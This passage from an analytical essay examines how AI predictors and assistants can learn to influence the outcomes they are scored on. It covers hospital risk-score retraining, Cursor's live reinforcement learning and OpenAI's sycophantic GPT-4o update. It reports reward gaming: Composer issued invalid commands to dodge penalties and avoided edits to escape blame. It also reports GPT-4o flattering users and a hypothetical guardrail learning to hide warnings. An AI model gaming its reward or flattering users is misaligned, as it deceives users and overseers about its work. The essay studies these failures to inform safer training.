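| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to a learner's reward in the current round but subtracts 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the current reward, so they should have defected, and without selection they did. But a learner that always defects earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0, so a program that compares learners tends to keep the cooperators. Population-based training makes such comparisons, and many learners trained with it cooperated.

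Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each move, also failed without selection, mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. A learner usually repeats its last move, so cooperating tends to coincide with the better rewards from having cooperated the move before, and the learner can credit those rewards to the current move. Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions carefully to produce this result, and without those conditions the learner always defected.

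They also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that sacrifices its current score then benefits whichever learner takes its place. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. It prevented all of the Q-learning failures.

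Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its subject, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. The experiment compared 20 learners with and without selection for accuracy, and was repeated 20 times. With selection, accuracy improved sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. This extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, and context swapping did not noticeably reduce it. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because each copy of the service develops a different audience, so a learner that suits one copy may not suit another.

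Krueger and colleagues built the opportunity for influence into all these small environments. Their experiments are good evidence that selection can undo short-sighted training, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens in real products.

### Retraining a risk score after doctors have used it

Evidence from medicine is closer to ordinary use. About 65% of US hospitals use AI-assisted predictive models, according to research described in Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025).

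*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson et al., 2020) gives the example of flu vaccination. People get vaccinated because their estimated risk is high. A model fitted to the next year's records may then estimate a much lower risk, which could suggest that vaccination is no longer necessary.

The retrained score is correct for patients whose doctors use the old score. But hospitals then replace the old score with the new one, which changes the treatment decisions that made the new score correct. The company forecast has the same problem. The second forecast, 7.8, is exactly right for a year in which investors read a forecast of 6, but investors will read 7.8 instead.

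Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk of emergency admission without treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the predicted risk is higher. A score of 60% leads them to cut the risk by 60%, to 24%. After retraining, the model gives a score of 24%, so doctors do less and cut the original 60% risk by only 24%, to 46%. With further retraining, the risk moves to 33%, then 40%, and eventually settles at 37.5%.

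If doctors treat everyone with a score above 50% and nobody below it, the scores may never settle. Treatment might cut some patients' risk from 60% to 10%. The retrained model would then score them at 10%, and doctors would stop treating them. The same high-risk patients would go untreated under every second version. Liley and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there is one score that retraining would leave unchanged, but that retraining ends up alternating between two values if doctors' treatment decisions change sharply enough around that score. Even when the scores settle, using them to decide whom to treat generally doesn't minimize illness for the amount of treatment available.

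Retraining on the latest records doesn't cause this problem when nobody acts on the score. Liley and colleagues mention EuroSCORE II, which can give heart-surgery patients a prognosis without being used to recommend for or against the operation. When doctors do act on a score, a holdout group of patients who aren't scored can provide data that the score hasn't influenced. Hospitals could also measure patients before and after treatment and model the treatment's effect directly, or combine new records with old ones. But with old records, it is hard to tell whether a model has become inaccurate because the disease changed or because the treatment worked.

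Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the old score and adding a new one, so that doctors act first on the old score and then on the new score for the risk that remains. The new score stays correct because doctors still give the treatment it assumes. In a simplified model, this approach can move every patient towards the same level of risk, but the amount of treatment has no limit, and under some conditions the scores change chaotically.

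Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston to test retraining. They simulated doctors acting on predictions of death and acute kidney injury, then trained models on the altered records. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results. A loss of specificity, the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, means more false alarms.

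| Simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then trains a new model to predict death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The kidney-injury result shows that an earlier model can affect a later model's training data even when the two predict different things. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so a developer's first mortality model can be trained on data that another developer's kidney-injury warnings have changed.

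In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients' care the predictions have affected. This is the medical equivalent of storing the forecast beside the profit. The size of the losses depends on how the simulated doctors responded, and real doctors may follow warnings less consistently, but the direction of the effect matches Liley and colleagues' mathematics.

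Testing each new version in a clinical trial would catch some of these failures, but trials are slow. The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that a randomized trial usually takes at least a year, and the model may be out of date before the trial ends. It also describes how a 2016 change in the definition of sepsis made models trained on the old definition unreliable. A hospital that retrains its sepsis model therefore has to separate the effects of a new definition from those of the earlier model's alerts.

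### Keeping the version that performed best

Developers can follow LawZero's rules in every training run and still reward influence when they choose which version of a predictor to build on. For example, they might deploy two versions and build the next one from whichever gave more accurate forecasts. Bengio and colleagues also ban this choice, but they allow developers to add the outcomes used in the comparison to a later dataset.

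This kind of selection needs a lot of data when the influence is weak. In the coin example, the steering forecast of 83.3% has an expected squared error only 0.004 lower than the stable forecast of 75%. If developers test each version on 100 separate tosses, the steering version scores better about 55% of the time, little better than chance. With about 29,000 tosses each, it scores better about 98% of the time. A team that publishes a few forecasts a month would rarely detect the difference, but a large online platform could collect enough data in minutes.

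Steering can also become more likely when new versions inherit changes from earlier ones. Suppose it requires ten small changes, each of which appears by chance in one version out of 20 and slightly improves accuracy after deployment. A single version has about a one in ten trillion chance of having all ten. But if developers make 20 variants of the best version from the previous round, and their tests are precise enough to find the best variant each time, they could accumulate all ten changes in a dozen or so rounds. Population-based training works this way. LawZero's predictor starts each run from random weights, so it can't inherit changes in an earlier version's weights. Developers could still carry over settings, labelling rules or a choice of prior that they kept because an earlier version did well.

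Buyers can apply the same pressure without seeing any training code. If banks renew their contracts with the supplier whose published forecasts were most accurate, that supplier can afford to train more models, and its competitors may copy its methods. The banks have then selected for whatever made the forecasts accurate, including any influence on borrowers, even though no developer rewarded that influence. The pressure is probably weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because buyers also care about price and service and switch suppliers slowly, but it could last through many generations of products.

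Choosing the most accurate version can also favour a less useful one. Suppose a patient has a 60% risk of falling ill without treatment. Version A predicts 60%, the doctor treats the patient, and the risk falls to 20%. Version B predicts 40%, the doctor does nothing, and the risk stays at 60%. The expected squared error is 0.32 for A and 0.28 for B, so B looks more accurate even though patients are three times as likely to fall ill when doctors use it. Liley and colleagues similarly warn that a hospital could reject an apparently better risk score because it seems to perform worse in use.

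A hospital could avoid that mistake by keeping the version whose patients did best, but this would select predictions for their consequences. A version that reported 90% for the same patient might frighten the doctor into treating even more intensively. If that helped, the hospital would prefer that version to the one that gave an honest estimate of 60%. Over several versions, it would unintentionally select for exaggeration.

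Developers can avoid both problems by comparing versions on the fixed dataset, or on recent outcomes from people for whom no version released an answer. Liley and colleagues likewise recommend a holdout group for a fair comparison between scores. Context swapping, which here means rotating versions between hospitals, would help less. It stops a version from benefiting later from changes it made to its own patients, but still rewards it for influencing the outcome it is currently predicting. A buyer usually has neither the fixed dataset nor a holdout group, and sees only how the published forecasts turned out.

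## Commercial and technical pressure to keep learning

In 2025 and 2026, companies and researchers kept AI systems current in at least five ways, which differ in how much a system can learn from the effects of its own answers. The fixed-data rule forbids a predictor to learn from anything its released answers caused. The unread rule lets it learn only from outcomes that no released answer influenced.

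| Method | What developers do | Breaks the fixed-data rule? | Breaks the unread rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Train a new version on newer text | No, if they close its data before releasing it | Yes, where earlier versions' answers influenced the events in the text |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | Continue training a model on its chats with users | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning from live reactions | Reward answers that users accept or approve of | Yes | Yes |
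| Training on resolved questions | Score new forecasts of events that are already over | No | No, if no earlier forecast of theirs influenced the events |
| Written memory | Save notes and supply them with later questions, leaving the weights unchanged | No | No |

Written memory breaks neither rule because it involves no training, though Bengio and colleagues exclude it by requiring a stateless predictor.

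Fine-tuning on conversations can reward influence even when no program computes a reward. If developers keep only the chats that ended with a satisfied user, the model learns to imitate answers that pleased people.

Periodic retraining was still the usual method in September 2025. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most other language model providers trained on static datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. GitHub has improved its own model for suggesting code edits through a series of such releases. A year later, releases could come much faster. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol about a week apart (Last Week in AI, 2026), though a new version number doesn't show how recent the training data is.

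### A coding model trained on accepted suggestions

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts what a programmer will do next. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. These predictions are performative because displaying a suggestion makes the programmer more likely to write it.

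Jackson and colleagues explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. This is almost the reverse of a counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody sees.

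The reward can favour a worse prediction. Suppose a programmer would write line A unprompted 30% of the time, and also accepts it 30% of the time when the editor suggests it. They would write line B only 10% of the time, but accept it 40% of the time because it looks plausible. Training favours B, with an expected reward of 0.15 compared with 0.05 for A. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method in which the editor records a rejection if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A correct prediction is therefore recorded as rejected if the user types the suggested line by hand.

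Cursor trains its Tab model with a policy gradient, which needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, not an older version's. The company therefore releases a new checkpoint, collects reactions and starts the next training step within about two hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The model that Cursor announced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. Cursor doesn't report whether the suggestions changed what programmers went on to write.

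By March 2026, Cursor was applying the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version every five hours, after checking it on standard tests. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

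Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

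Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain when a model doesn't do its job. Those complaints protect against cheating that annoys users, but not against answers that users like and shouldn't.

### The GPT-4o update that pleased its testers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. GPT-4o was a chatbot trained partly on approval, so the case is weak evidence about predictors without goals, but it shows how users' reactions can influence a model at two separate stages.

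The first was training. OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The second was the decision to launch. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its tests on fixed datasets also looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

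Rewarding approval would distort a forecast even if the forecast had no effect on the event. Suppose a restaurant has a 30% chance of surviving its first year. If 40% of owners would give a thumbs-up to a forecast of 30%, and 70% would give a thumbs-up to a forecast of 60%, training on approval favours the 60% forecast. A proper scoring rule would favour 30%, because it scores the forecast against whether the restaurant survives, which doesn't depend on the owner's approval.

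OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This could reduce flattery that people soon regret. But it would still reward a model for the consequences of its answers, and over a longer period, so it could also favour answers that make people depend on the model. OpenAI later committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when live tests look good, which is closer to what a predictor without goals would need.

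Memory can add to the problem even when the weights don't change. OpenAI saw stored information about a user make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general.

### Forecasters trained on events that are already over

Developers can train a forecaster on real outcomes without letting it affect those outcomes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label* with Qwen3-32B, an open language model whose original training data ended before the events it had to predict.

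1. The software collects news published before a chosen date and writes a yes-or-no question about a later event.
2. The model reads only that news and produces four separate forecasts.
3. A second language model, whose weights never change, looks up what happened. It never sees the forecasts.
4. The software scores each forecast with the logarithmic rule. Training then reinforces the reasoning behind forecasts that scored above the average of the four and discourages the rest.

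Suppose the event happened and the four forecasts were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Their scores are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, averaging −0.81, so training reinforces the last two. This is a policy gradient, which can reward influence when forecasts affect outcomes. Here all four forecasts are scored against the same finished event, so influence can't raise a score. In effect every answer is unread, and no one has to be denied help to get the label.

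Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions and tested it on later ones. On 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better), while a related model seven times as large scored 0.211. They used a fixed training procedure and didn't use results on held-out questions to choose a version of the model.

Other developers have reported similar gains. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Some training questions came from after the test period, so part of the gain may reflect knowledge of later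 events.

Mantic also trained the model without its research summaries and forecasting tools. That version gained only 3 points and never matched an untrained model that had both. For this system, the summaries and tools helped more than training on outcomes did.

The newest of these systems also learns how to search. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search for material published before each question's cutoff. The average number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The model had nearly the same error as Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 compared with 0.256) at about 5% of the cost, though Anthropic had released newer models by then.

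All these forecasters start from ordinary language models, so they don't meet LawZero's requirements for labelled data and random starting weights. But their use of outcomes is compatible with both safeguards.

### From old questions to a daily loop

Forecasters can also train on questions about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this daily. Each evening, it gives a model 500 questions that should be settled the next day, lets the model search the web and stores its forecasts. The following evening, it looks up the outcomes, scores the forecasts and updates the model's weights. Over eight days, three small open models became more accurate and better calibrated.

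The system discarded about 36% of the questions because their outcomes were not yet available at the scheduled time. Training therefore favours events that official sources report quickly. Because the horizon is one day, the model is also not directly trained to forecast a year ahead.

The daily cycle doesn't require anyone to read the forecasts. If the software keeps every forecast private until the outcome is known, the method is a form of unread scoring. But if a company sells the forecasts to traders each evening, the same training code breaks both rules, because the traders' reactions can affect the next day's labels.

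A developer could easily drift from scoring unread answers to scoring answers that affect the world, because a good forecaster is worth selling. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a $52 profit from simulated bets on Polymarket. Real bets, unlike simulated ones, can move the prices that other traders see.

Developers are planning further steps in this direction. Turtel and colleagues describe feedback loops during deployment as "under active exploration". Mantic wants to train larger models and may make searching for information part of training. Cursor is preparing for tasks that run for hours before a user responds, and is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Such a version could influence how a company writes code and then learn from that company's reactions to similar code.

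### Will a predictor that can't learn from use fall behind?

The case for learning from use is strongest when a product's purpose is to please its users. Cursor can closely simulate the computer on which Composer works, but finds the person instructing it much harder to simulate. Records from before deployment can't show how people will respond to a new assistant, and those responses determine whether customers stay. A competitor that updates every few hours could also correct mistakes sooner.

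But Cursor compares its updated models with their predecessors, not with a model trained on the same reactions in one scheduled run. Its results therefore don't show how much of the gain depends on updating so quickly.

For forecasts of public events, there is less reason to learn from use. The large gains in experiments by Mantic and Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind *Future-as-Label*, came from training on events that were already over. Scheduled training can also keep a forecaster fairly current. If developers close a new dataset every three months and need one month to train and test the model, its data will be between one and four months old while people are using it, or two and a half months on average. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice news questions fell by about 19% a year after its cutoff. At that rate, a forecaster would lose about 4% of its accuracy in two and a half months,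 and recent documents could recover some of that.

A predictor used as a guardrail needs to keep up with the agents it checks. If companies release new agents every few weeks, a guardrail trained months earlier may not recognize their methods. Developers can run each new agent in an isolated test system and add the records to the next fixed dataset. The guardrail's released answers would not have influenced those records.

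Learning from its users' reactions would be especially risky for a guardrail. Suppose it warns engineers whenever a patch has a 10% chance of destroying a hospital's records. Nine times out of ten nothing would have happened, so the engineers may come to dismiss most of the warnings. If the chance of them accepting a warning fell below 25%, a guardrail trained on Cursor's simplified reward would learn to stop showing it, even though a 10% chance of losing the records is plainly worth a warning.

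Competition may still discourage companies from trying such a design. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said leading companies focus on small changes to their current methods because they fear falling behind. Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable than existing systems, reasoning that companies would have invested more in it if it were. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then. Training a model at the scale of the leading ones would cost billions, so money may be a bigger obstacle for LawZero than keeping the data current.

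### What each compromise keeps

Developers who want some of the benefits of learning from use have several intermediate options.

| Compromise | Protection kept | How current the predictor stays |
|---|---|---|
| Log every released answer and use the log in the next scheduled run | Training gives no reward for influence, and the next version can learn which changes the answers caused | Current on all subjects at each run |
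| Keep a permanent holdout group | Labels are free of the released answers' influence | Current where there are many similar cases, but learning is slow |
| Update only on matters the predictor can't affect | Nearly full, if developers identify those matters correctly | Current within a day on some subjects, with no updates on others |
| Never choose versions by live results | Removes one source of reward for influence, but leaves effects in the data | No loss of new facts, but some failures take longer to find |

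Logging requires the least extra work, because companies such as Cursor already record what their models suggest and how users respond. But a log protects the predictor only if developers use it as evidence about the world. If they use it to reward the answers that worked best, they are using Cursor's method with a longer delay.

A holdout group would be unusually easy to run for code completion. If Cursor hid the suggestions for 1% of its 400 million daily requests, it could see what programmers do unaided in about 4 million cases a day. Each label would arrive within seconds or minutes, and the programmer would only have to type a little more. The commercial objection is that training on these cases would teach Tab to predict what programmers would have written, when customers may prefer suggestions that are better than their own code.

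To update a predictor only on matters it can't affect, someone has to sort the questions. Han and colleagues' examples include the highest temperature in Dallas, the price of a type of hog in China and the words Google will use in its next earnings call. A published forecast can't change the temperature, but farmers who read a price forecast might sell their hogs early, and an executive could say a particular word because people had bet on it. Market prices are an even riskier training target. The forum post *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes first training a model to predict Polymarket prices, which made training more stable, and then switching to real outcomes to avoid the biases the prices introduced. The predictor shouldn't sort the questions itself, because it could then affect which of its answers count, as Composer did with its broken commands.

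If OpenAI had refused to choose versions by live results, it would not have had its main reason for launching the GPT-4o update. It might have launched the update anyway, because the tests on fixed data also looked good. OpenAI discovered how serious the problem was only after the full release, so developers still need to monitor released versions and withdraw harmful ones.

Developers could use live results to withdraw a version that causes harms listed in advance, but never to rank versions by accuracy or popularity. With one release a month, this gives at most 12 yes-or-no decisions a year, a far weaker signal than reactions to hundreds of millions of requests a day. These decisions would still select versions by their consequences to some extent. On a strict reading of the ban that Bengio and colleagues propose, developers could withdraw a version but couldn't use that decision to choose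 the settings for the next one.
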